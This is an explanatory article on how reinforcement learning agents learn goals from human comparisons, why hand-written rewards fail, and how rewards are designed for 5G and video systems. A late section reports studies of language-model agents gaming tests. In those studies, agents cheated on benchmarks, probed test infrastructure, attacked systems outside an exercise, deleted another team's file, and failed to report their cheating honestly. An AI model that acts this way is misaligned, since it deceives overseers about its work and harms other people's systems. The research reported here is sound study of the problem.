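# How reinforcement learning agents learn their goals by asking people

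## What does it mean for a learning agent to ask about its goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward comes from a reward function, a rule that somebody normally writes before training starts. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Few practical tasks come with a score, though, and a person who has to invent one can easily leave out part of what they want.

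Some methods begin training without a finished reward function. For instance, the program shows a person two examples of behaviour and asks which is better. It estimates a reward function from the answers, trains on the estimate, and asks more questions as training continues. To ask, the program only has to select a question by some rule, display it and store the reply, so it needs neither curiosity nor language.

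### A scheduler as a learning agent

A mobile network is a useful example because its goal is a compromise. A base station, the radio site that phones connect to, runs a packet scheduler, which is software that shares out the radio channel among the phones in range. In 5G, the scheduler has to make a new decision in every time slot, in less than a millisecond, as Kela, Liu and Valcarce note in *From Simulation to Practice* (2024). Suppose a cell has two phones, one close to the mast and one at the edge of coverage, and the scheduler serves one of them per slot. Serving the near phone increases throughput (data delivered per second) because its signal is better, but it also increases delay because packets for the far phone wait in a queue.

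In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. In this example, it is how long each phone's packets have waited and how good each signal is. The *action* is the choice of phone. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "serve the near phone unless the other has waited more than 20 ms". A *trajectory*, written ξ, is one recorded run of states and actions. *Knowledge-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning in 5G Scheduler Design* (2020) describes a scheduler in similar terms. Its state combines signal quality with the waiting time at the head of each queue, its action is the number of slices of spectrum that each user gets, and its reward is the number of packets that users successfully receive in that time slot.

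Researchers bundle these parts into a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list its ingredients: states, actions, the probability of reaching each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor enters through the *return*, the score of a whole trajectory:

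R(ξ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the first slot, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. The agent trains to find the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 slots from now is multiplied by about 0.37, and a steady reward of 3 per slot gives a return of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300.

The choice of the discount factor γ is part of the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Joint User Scheduling and Link Configuration in Millimeter-wave Networks* (2022), the reward counts packets that leave the queue. Discounting makes a packet sent soon worth more than the same packet sent later, so the agent is rewarded for short delays even though the reward has no delay term.

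### True objective, written reward, reward model

The word "goal" can refer to three things, and much of this subject depends on distinguishing them. The *true objective* is what the person wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written reward* is the formula a designer puts into the MDP to represent that objective. A *reward model* is a function that a program fits to people's answers to estimate the true objective.

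*xDiff* (Yan, Zeng and Hou, 2025) provides an example of a written reward from a working 5G testbed. The paper describes training a controller to manage interference between neighbouring cells. Each phone has a throughput demand and a delay demand. The reward subtracts the fraction by which service falls short of each demand and adds nothing for exceeding it, so a phone that needs 50 Mbit/s and gets 40 has a throughput shortfall of 0.2. Two weights per cell set the relative importance of throughput and delay shortfalls. Network operators choose those weights, which stay fixed during training. If an operator picks them badly, training will not reveal it, because the agent receives only the weighted total. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues more broadly that people define the states and actions as well as the reward, however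 autonomous the learning looks afterwards.

Some invented figures for the two-phone cell show how the true objective, the written reward and the reward model can differ. Each run is described by two features, φ: throughput in units of 10 Mbit/s, and delay in units of 10 ms with a minus sign. The reward per slot is w·φ, the weighted sum of these features. If behaviour is steady, the return is a multiple of this reward, so comparing rewards per slot is enough. In this example, the operator cares equally about one unit of each feature, so the true weights are w = (1, 1). An engineer in a hurry writes a reward with w = (1, 0.5), and a reward model fitted to a few answers has w = (1, 1.2).

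| Run | Throughput | Delay | φ | True objective (1, 1) | Written reward (1, 0.5) | Reward model (1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly serves the near phone | 60 Mbit/s | 40 ms | (6, −4) | 2 | **4** | 1.2 |
| B: divides slots more evenly | 40 Mbit/s | 10 ms | (4, −1) | **3** | 3.5 | **2.8** |
| C: always serves the longest wait | 30 Mbit/s | 5 ms | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.4 |

An agent that trains on the written reward will learn to behave as in run A and will succeed by that measure, although the operator would have preferred run B. The reward model also has the wrong weight, but it ranks B first, which is enough for choosing among these runs.

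Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a fixed part of the environment. A learned reward model gives the designer more freedom, but it makes the system more complicated and adds another component that can be wrong.

### The query loop

A *query* is a question that the agent puts to a person about the goal. Take the two-phone cell again, fix the weight on throughput at 1, and let the program start with no knowledge of the weight on delay, w, except that it is positive. Training then goes round a loop:

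1. **Act.** The current policy runs the cell for a while and the program stores the trajectories, among them A, B and C.
2. **Choose a query.** The program picks A against B, because small values of w favour A and large values favour B.
3. **Get an answer.** The operator looks at the two runs and prefers B.
4. **Update the reward model.** B scores higher only if 4 − w > 6 − 4w, which means w > 2/3. The engineer's 0.5 is out.
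5. **Retrain the policy.** The agent trains on the updated reward model and serves the far phone more often.
6. **Ask again.** The program now puts B against C. The operator prefers B again, so 4 − w > 3 − 0.5w, and w < 2.

Two answers have placed w between 2/3 and 2. B beats both alternatives throughout this wide interval, so if these were the only behaviours available, a third question would be wasted. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built their method on the observation that an agent can often find a good policy with only a rough idea of the reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise aims for a reward model whose best policy scores well under the true reward, using as few queries as possible. The arithmetic above assumes that the operator never makes mistakes. Because people do,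 practical methods usually make some weights less probable after an answer instead of ruling them out.

The general algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues likewise alternates between learning the reward (draw queries from stored trajectories, add the answers to a dataset, refit the model) and ordinary reinforcement learning on the current reward estimate. The person does not have to be present all the time, and the agent keeps acting while it waits for a reply, as a scheduler that acts every millisecond must.

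Reward learning and policy training interfere with each other. Each update to the reward model changes the target while the policy is still being trained towards it. The policy also determines which trajectories the agent can ask about. If the agent never serves the far phone, there is no recording like B to show the operator. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma as whether to visit situations that look bad but would help to determine the reward.

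The loop assumes that interacting with the environment takes little effort and querying a person takes much more, as *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* states explicitly. This assumption fits scheduling well. The 21-cell simulation that Kela and colleagues used for training produced 1,512 scheduling decisions in each interval, each with its own reward, and about 450,000 of them within the first 400 intervals. A person could not realistically score even one interval's decisions by hand, but a reward model trained on a modest number of human answers can.

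### Learning without asking, and asking for something else

A learner is passive when the data it gets do not depend on what it still needs to find out. Demonstrations are one source of such data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person performs the task and the program infers a reward function that would explain the performance. Kaufmann and colleagues list the difficulties: many different reward functions explain the same demonstration, good demonstrations may be unobtainable, the learner has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and people do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Good human demonstrations are nearly impossible to obtain in radio scheduling, since nobody can assign slots by hand every millisecond. An existing scheduling program can serve as the demonstrator instead, and Kela and colleagues used one to guide the early training of one of their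 agents. But such a program has its own built-in goal, which may not be the operator's.

A fixed set of ratings or comparisons is passive too. Suppose an operator has compared a thousand random pairs of runs. Many of those pairs will look like B against a run with 30 Mbit/s and 40 ms of delay, which is worse on both counts. Every positive weight on delay predicts the same answer, so the program learns nothing from it. A program that selects its own queries can skip such pairs. Statisticians and computer scientists call this active learning, and its advantage is that the person's time goes to questions whose answers the program can't already predict.

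Agents can also ask for help with an action, which is different from asking about the goal. In *Ask-AC* (2022), a classifier flags states in which the agent is uncertain. The program sends the state to an advisor, carries out whatever action the advisor names, and trains the policy to copy that action so that the agent needs less help later. *Learning to Trust* (2025) adds an explicit "ask" action that requests a suggestion. In one of its test problems, a chase, the agent has to stand still to ask while its target keeps moving. Interpreting a suggestion requires already knowing how valuable each action is, so the method presupposes the goal. For the scheduler, a question about an action would be "which phone should I serve now?", while a question about the goal would be "which of these two runs do you prefer?", and the answer to the latter bears on every later slot.

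The boundary between asking for advice about actions and asking about the goal is not perfectly sharp. Advice about actions also carries information about what the adviser wants, and Kaufmann and colleagues count it among the kinds of feedback from which an agent can learn a reward function. The distinction depends on how the agent uses the reply. If the agent treats it as evidence about the reward function, it has in effect asked about its goal.

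### Where the idea came from

People find it very hard to say how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Decision analysis, the study of how to make choices systematically, addresses this with the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one. The odds at which the two seem equally good give a number for the strength of the preference. Regan and Boutilier applied this kind of elicitation to MDPs, asking yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward exceeds some value. They chose the questions by minimax regret, a worst-case measure of loss. In other work human trainers supplied the reward themselves, as in the experiments of Isbell and colleagues in 2001 and in Knox and Stone's TAMER system of 2009, where a person scored the agent's actions. This requires constant attention and consistent numbers. In 2011 two groups,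 led by Akrour and by Cheng, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces the numbers with comparisons. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) reviews this literature. The comparisons may concern single actions, states or whole trajectories. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) reports that trajectories are the most common choice, since an expert can judge a complete run by its result. Christiano and colleagues combined comparisons with deep neural networks in 2017, and from 2019 researchers applied the approach to language models. By the time ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022, it was called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

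### How much asking there is in RLHF

In most RLHF, the model seldom picks the question. Lambert describes how a company typically obtains its comparisons: it signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions for the raters, and receives the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The answers that raters compare should come from a recent version of the model in training, so data collection does respond to changes in the model, but slowly and under the staff's control.

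Textbook terms can obscure whether an agent chooses what to ask. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which can collect more during training. Online collection keeps the examples fresh, but it doesn't necessarily select the informative ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), the online algorithm updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, but it generates sixteen responses to each prompt and picks two at random to compare. Only the "information-directed" version also tracks the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to guide the selection.

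With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this last version matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Better questions account for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the winning algorithm also updates continuously and uses a modified training rule. The answers came from a simulated teacher, a large reward model that the team had trained on real human feedback. Researchers are still studying how to select comparisons. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to send for judgement, includes among its baselines a training procedure that simply samples both responses from the current model.

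## Why do hand-written reward functions go wrong?

The most faithful reward function is often the simplest one, which gives 1 when the agent has done what the person wanted and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is *sparse*, so an agent that learns by trial and error has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident. If an operator gave the scheduler one mark at the end of each day, it would make more than 86 million decisions between marks, with no indication of which ones had helped.

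Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Sutton and Barto advise against this in their standard textbook, saying that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that Sutton and Barto disregard their own advice when one of their algorithms needs a bonus for exploring.

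Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and corporate research divisions who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had used reward shaping, and 15 had started from someone else's function. Only ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task. The most common check, used by 18, was watching the trained agent. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to remove it, but this procedure leaves in place any loophole that nobody notices.

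### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose the engineer in the scheduling example has the right weights, w = (1, 1), so that run B earns the most reward at 3 per slot, ahead of C with 2.5 and A with 2. To speed up slow training, the engineer adds a bonus of 1 for every slot in which delay is under 10 ms. Only run C, at 5 ms, qualifies. It now earns 3.5 per slot and overtakes B, so the agent learns to serve whichever phone has waited longest and gives up 10 Mbit/s that the operator wanted. The engineer meant the bonus only to guide the agent's search, but the algorithm maximizes the total reward, including the bonus.

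In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give such a hint safely. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state according to how promising it looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

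Each Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. (If the task can end, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state.) Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

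For the scheduler, let Φ be 1 when delay is under 10 ms and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. The agent gains 0.99 in the slot when delay drops below 10 ms, loses 0.01 for every slot it stays there, and loses 1 when delay rises again. If all three runs start with long queues, the extra terms add nothing to any of the returns, which remain 200 for A, 300 for B and 250 for C. C's return was 350 under the engineer's original bonus. The potential-based version still rewards the agent immediately for cutting the delay, which is what the engineer wanted the bonus to do.

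Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designer started with, so it can't correct a wrong reward. If the hurried engineer added it to the reward with w = (1, 0.5), run A would still be optimal under those weights.

### An agent that never leaves the water

Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, which they adapted from work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009. The agent spends 200 time steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between. At each step it can move, eat or drink. Its goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. Eating removes hunger for only one step, and doesn't work if the agent is thirsty. Drinking removes thirst, but there is a 10% chance at each step that it returns. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and walks back.

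The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table gives the true measure of the task, a reward that participant P25 wrote in Booth's study, and the reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto had found to work best in a version of the task with no time limit.

| State | True measure | P25's reward | Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
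| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each of P25's numbers looks sensible on its own. The reward is highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and lowest when it is both. P25 also reasoned that being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, presumably because a thirsty agent cannot eat. Yet the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

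By a rough calculation, an agent earns more by staying at the water than by making a trip to the food. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and constant drinking keeps thirst away. On a successful trip, the agent earns 2.7 points by walking nine steps to the food at 0.3 each. It then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and earns about 10. It walks back thirsty, nine steps at −1 each, and takes a drink for 0.3. The total is 4 points in 29 steps, whereas an agent that spends those 29 steps at the water earns 8.7. Even this overstates the trip's value, because the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty again.

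Each step of eating earns the agent 0.7 more than a step at the water, so ten of them gain 7 points. Each thirsty step on the way home earns it 1.3 less than a step at the water, so nine of them lose 11.7, which is more than it gained by eating. The same trip gains 5.1 and loses 0.36 under the reward in the last column, so the agent goes to eat. That reward also encourages drinking, since it makes hunger with thirst slightly worse than hunger alone, but the difference is too small to outweigh the reward for eating.

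### Thirty experts and four numbers

P25 was one of 30 people at four US research universities whom Booth and colleagues asked to train the best agent they could in an hour. Participants chose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and described their reasoning aloud. They qualified as experts if they had used or studied reinforcement learning in research, or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. They could see a graph of the true score and watch their agent, and they would earn a $10 bonus if it ranked in the top ten.

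To judge a submission, the researchers computed the best policy under the participant's reward and compared its true score with the best achievable. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had written a reward that passed. Only 47% had written one that also passed with food and water in opposite corners, so 53% had failed to encode the task. For example, participant P23 chose the rewards (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), in the order of the table. When food and water are three steps apart, ten steps of eating gain 5 points compared with staying at the water, and walking back thirsty loses 1.65. When they are nine steps apart, the walk back loses 4.95, and the risk of becoming thirsty on the way out keeps the agent at the water. Someone who tested this reward only with food and water close together would see the agent behave perfectly.

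In the recordings, 83% of the experts talked at some point about how good or bad each state was and set the rewards accordingly. This points to a cause of faulty reward functions, because the algorithm adds up rewards over time. A mediocre state that the agent can stay in indefinitely may therefore be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of the experts mentioned accumulation. One of them, P23, explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave that state 0.5.

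This shaping was unnecessary because every algorithm on offer could learn the task from the true measure alone, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Still, 97% of participants shaped their rewards. Booth and colleagues interpret the results as support for treating a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than a definition of it.

One small gridworld is a narrow basis for generalising about reward design, but its true measure is known exactly, so a failure rate can be calculated. In most practical tasks nobody has such a measure, so a reward like P25's would be harder to detect.

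### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer who adjusts the reward function by trial and error until the agent learns also tailors it to that particular agent. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it performs better than an alternative in the setup on which the designer tuned it but worse across a wider range of setups.

Researchers tested 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by how much the agent ate during training, changed one setting, and ranked them again. If the quality of a reward did not depend on the setup, the two rankings would agree. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. Some difference is expected because the discount factor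 is part of the goal. The learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, is not part of the goal, yet when it was changed from 0.25 to 0.05, the correlation was only 0.11.

Switching algorithms had similar effects. With one neural-network method, DDQN, the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) led agents to spend an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over the course of training. With another, A2C, the same reward led to an average of 107 steps without hunger. For A2C and a related method, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards the researchers compared was the true measure.

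The experts' rewards had the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit. The researchers counted a submission as overfit if any reward the participant had discarded did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is easy to meet, but some differences were very large. Participant P20 abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

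Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define two reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help a particular algorithm learn. Designers can then adjust the second as often as necessary and still judge the result by the first.

### Are people without training any worse?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared two ways of telling a machine what to do. A *goal* here is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a *reward* is a table of points for taking certain actions while certain facts hold. Most of the participants, who were recruited online, had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote both a goal and a reward to produce the behaviour shown.

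Participants wrote 21 of the 45 rewards correctly, but only eight of the 45 goals. They often listed facts that had been true along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, although the robot had put it down by the end. When the researchers changed the videos to show facts becoming false and tested five more people, the difference nearly disappeared: 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards were correct. In another variant, 15 people did only the suitcase task and attached points to facts but not actions. They got ten right with each method. A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour from a given goal or reward, and chose the right video more than 90% of the time with either.

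So the beginners were about as good at writing rewards as at writing goals, although they found rewards more tiring and took about 80% longer to write them. But in the main test 24 of the 45 rewards (53%) were wrong, which happens to equal the failure rate of Booth's experts. Four of the 21 correct rewards also allowed some other behaviour to score equally well.

The tasks lacked much of what made the experts fail. Each had six or seven facts and four or five actions, nothing happened by chance, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. P25's reward fails because an agent can stay at the water and keep collecting points. The participants also had a video of the behaviour to reproduce, whereas a designer usually has only a rough idea of what good behaviour looks like. The study is good evidence that people are not confused by numbers as such, but it has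 little bearing on whether they can foresee which behaviour will score highest when those numbers are added up over many steps.

### The same problem in the language models of 2026

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software and carry out other long tasks. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. This check is still a hand-written reward, so it can have loopholes. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as models "converging on unintended solutions" that bring a high reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote a classic set of gridworlds as text tasks and found that language models exploit flawed objectives there too.

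How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks that covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all. The estimates are quite uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

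In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. All five models in the analysis cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Models searched the internet for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI also found that models did not reliably report the cheating when asked. The cheating rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks, models and definitions of cheating differ.

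### The score or the model?

In Hungry Thirsty, the four reward numbers are entirely at fault, because the agent begins with no habits and would leave the water if the numbers were better. But a language model already has habits from earlier training when it takes a test, so if it cheats, the cause may be the test's scoring, the model's habits, or both.

Researchers can measure how much cheating comes from flawed scoring by fixing the test and keeping the same models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced the exploit rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. Most of the cheating therefore depended on loopholes that a more careful designer could have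 closed.

Unclear rules also account for some cheating. A model that looks up a solution online may be breaking a rule that nobody stated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Vague rules can't explain the remaining 8.5%. Four models cheated more under added instructions, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

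Giving different models the same test helps separate their disposition to cheat from the effects of the test, though differences in ability complicate the comparison. In Gray Swan's test, all the models faced the same 25 scenarios with the same loopholes, so the scoring alone can't explain why one almost never cheated and another cheated in most runs. But a model that can do the job honestly has less reason to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, so a low cheating rate on one test may partly mean that the test was easy for that model.

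A model's tendency to exploit loopholes can come from faulty scoring earlier in training. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, an online research post, training on examples of minor reward hacking raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks involving serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the hacking carry over. A loophole in a training task can therefore keep causing harm after the designer has fixed or discarded the task.

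Models can pick up the habit of cheating from teammates without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six models as agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Vaid then moved agents to a new problem with an empty record. Those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record, although the new problem gave the first group no more reason to cheat.

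## Why is a reward hard to write for networks and wireless systems?

A network operator has several goals that compete for the same radio spectrum, whereas the designer in Hungry Thirsty had one goal and could measure it exactly. The usual reward is a weighted sum of KPIs (key performance indicators, the measurements a network already reports), as in the two-phone example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys learning-based control of radio networks. It describes rewards for managing radio resources that combine throughput, latency, fairness and energy use, and rewards for steering traffic between cells that combine load balancing with penalties for handovers.

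### What a weighted sum leaves out

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its KPI. Suppose the engineer in the two-phone example keeps both weights at 1 but records throughput in Mbit/s and delay in seconds. Run A then scores 60 − 0.04 = 59.96 and run B scores 40 − 0.01 = 39.99, so the agent practically ignores delay. Designers usually rescale the terms to prevent this. In *Multi-objective Scheduling in Wireless Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toure, Tsilimantos and colleagues ran three ordinary schedulers for 50 episodes each, recorded the rewards, and rescaled each kind of reward by its average and spread. This stops one term from dominating the others by accident, but the scale then depends on how much each KPI varied in those runs, not on how important it is.

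A weighted sum also lets a gain in one KPI offset any loss in another, which service contracts don't allow. The service targets in *CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) include at least 3.5 Mbit/s for each active broadband user, and a delay below 5 ms with packet loss below 0.5% for time-critical traffic. Suppose the operator of the two-phone cell has promised a delay of at most 20 ms. Run A breaks that promise with a delay of 40 ms. If a better signal raised its throughput to 80 Mbit/s, its reward with weights of (1, 1) would be 8 − 4 = 4, which is higher than run B's 3, even though the delay would still be 40 ms. A larger weight on delay would only increase the throughput needed to offset the broken promise.

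An operator's priorities also change. It may want to save energy at night and maximise throughput in the evening, but a policy trained on one set of reward weights makes a fixed trade-off between the two. The operator can retrain the policy for each new set of weights, which takes a lot of computation, or store a separate policy for each, which takes a lot of memory.

Finally, many KPIs only approximate what people want. A base station can't measure how long a packet takes to reach an application on the phone, so engineers often count the bytes waiting in the station's transmission buffer instead. Delays elsewhere on the route don't affect that count. Even a perfect measurement of delay would only approximate quality of experience (QoE), which is how good the service seems to the user. Someone watching a film notices when the picture freezes but doesn't notice 40 ms of delay.

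### Twelve agents with different rewards

Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN*, tested how much such design choices matter. They trained 12 agents to control a base station on Colosseum, a large emulator that connects real radios through simulated radio conditions. The base station served six users in three *slices*, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. The broadband slice needed throughput, the machine-type slice (for sensors and similar devices) needed to send many small packets, and the time-critical slice needed low latency. The reward in each step was

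w₁ × throughput + w₂ × packets sent + w₃ × bytes in the buffer

with one term for each slice and a negative w₃, because a full buffer means delay.

The researchers set one version of the weights by giving each slice a priority number and dividing it by the highest value the slice's KPI had reached. The priority numbers were 1,000, 456 and 1, and the highest values were 13.88 Mbit/s, 304 packets and 20,186 bytes. The weight on packets was therefore 456/304 = 1.5, about six times its default value. They raised it because the default weights had tended to favour broadband at the expense of the machine-type slice.

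The table gives median results for four of the agents. Some agents could change only how much spectrum each slice received ("slicing"), while others could also change the scheduling rule within each slice.

| Weights | What the agent controls | Discount factor γ | Broadband throughput | Machine-type packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Slicing and scheduling | 0.5 | 4.168 Mbit/s | 16 |
| Default | Slicing | 0.5 | 4.114 Mbit/s | 26 |
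| Default | Slicing | 0.99 | 3.636 Mbit/s | 37 |
| More weight on packets | Slicing and scheduling | 0.5 | 4.208 Mbit/s | 21 |

The first three agents trained with identical weights, yet the number of packets ranged from 16 to 37. Multiplying the weight on packets by about six raised the count only from 16 to 21, and throughput rose by 1%, though one might have expected it to fall. The time-critical slice had a median buffer of zero bytes in every row, so its term in the reward hardly distinguished these agents. An operator could not have worked out from the weights alone how to get 30 packets.

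A follow-up by the same group, *PandORA* (2024), compared 23 agents and automated their training. The user writes the goal in a short file that lists the slices, the KPIs and the weights. One example file has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and −1, with the −1 applied to the fullest buffer in the time-critical slice. Without the minus sign, the file would reward the agent for letting queues grow. The study also found that more frequent decisions could increase broadband throughput by about 99%, so results can depend heavily on choices unrelated to the goal.

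### Hard limits and automatic tuning

Engineers can take the promises out of the weighted sum by using constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within stated limits. For the two-phone cell, the designer could ask for the highest throughput with a delay of at most 20 ms. Run A breaks that limit, and B beats C with 40 Mbit/s against 30. Lu and colleagues describe several slicing controllers that treat service guarantees this way. The method suits goals that are limits, but somebody still has to choose those limits, and a promise may become impossible to keep when radio conditions worsen.

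Another reply is to let a program search for the weights. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Facebook's web video player. The player downloads a video in chunks of a few seconds and chooses a bitrate for each. A higher bitrate gives a sharper picture, but playback stalls if a chunk arrives late. The reward for each chunk was

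r = w_b · b^(v_b) − w_d · d^(v_d) + w_c · 1(d > 0)

where b is the bitrate, d is the stall time, and the last term applies only if there was a stall. That leaves five numbers to set. The team wanted to beat Facebook's existing algorithm on both picture quality and stalling, and nobody could say in advance which five numbers would achieve this.

They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. Each trial trained an agent in a simulator with one set of five numbers and measured its average quality and stall rate. A statistical model then predicted the results for untried settings, with the uncertainty of each prediction, and the program used these predictions to choose the next trials. It looked for the highest quality among settings that increased stalling by no more than 5%. After 64 random settings, three further rounds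 were enough to get close to the best trade-offs available, including some that beat the existing algorithm on both quality and stalling. Engineers could then choose from the resulting policies.

The team replaced the chosen neural network with a simple linear rule that engineers could inspect, and tested it for a week on more than 30 million viewing sessions around the world. Average bitrate rose by 1.6% and stalls fell by 0.4%. On slow connections, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The gains are small, but they come from real traffic, whereas most results in this field come from simulators or emulators. People also watched for 0.2% longer, the only one of these figures that measures what viewers did.

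The search worked because the team could state its target in terms of two measurements. If every setting had improved one and worsened the other, the program could have plotted the possible compromises, but someone would still have had to choose one, because optimisation could not show how much extra stalling viewers would accept for a sharper picture.

### One policy for many priorities

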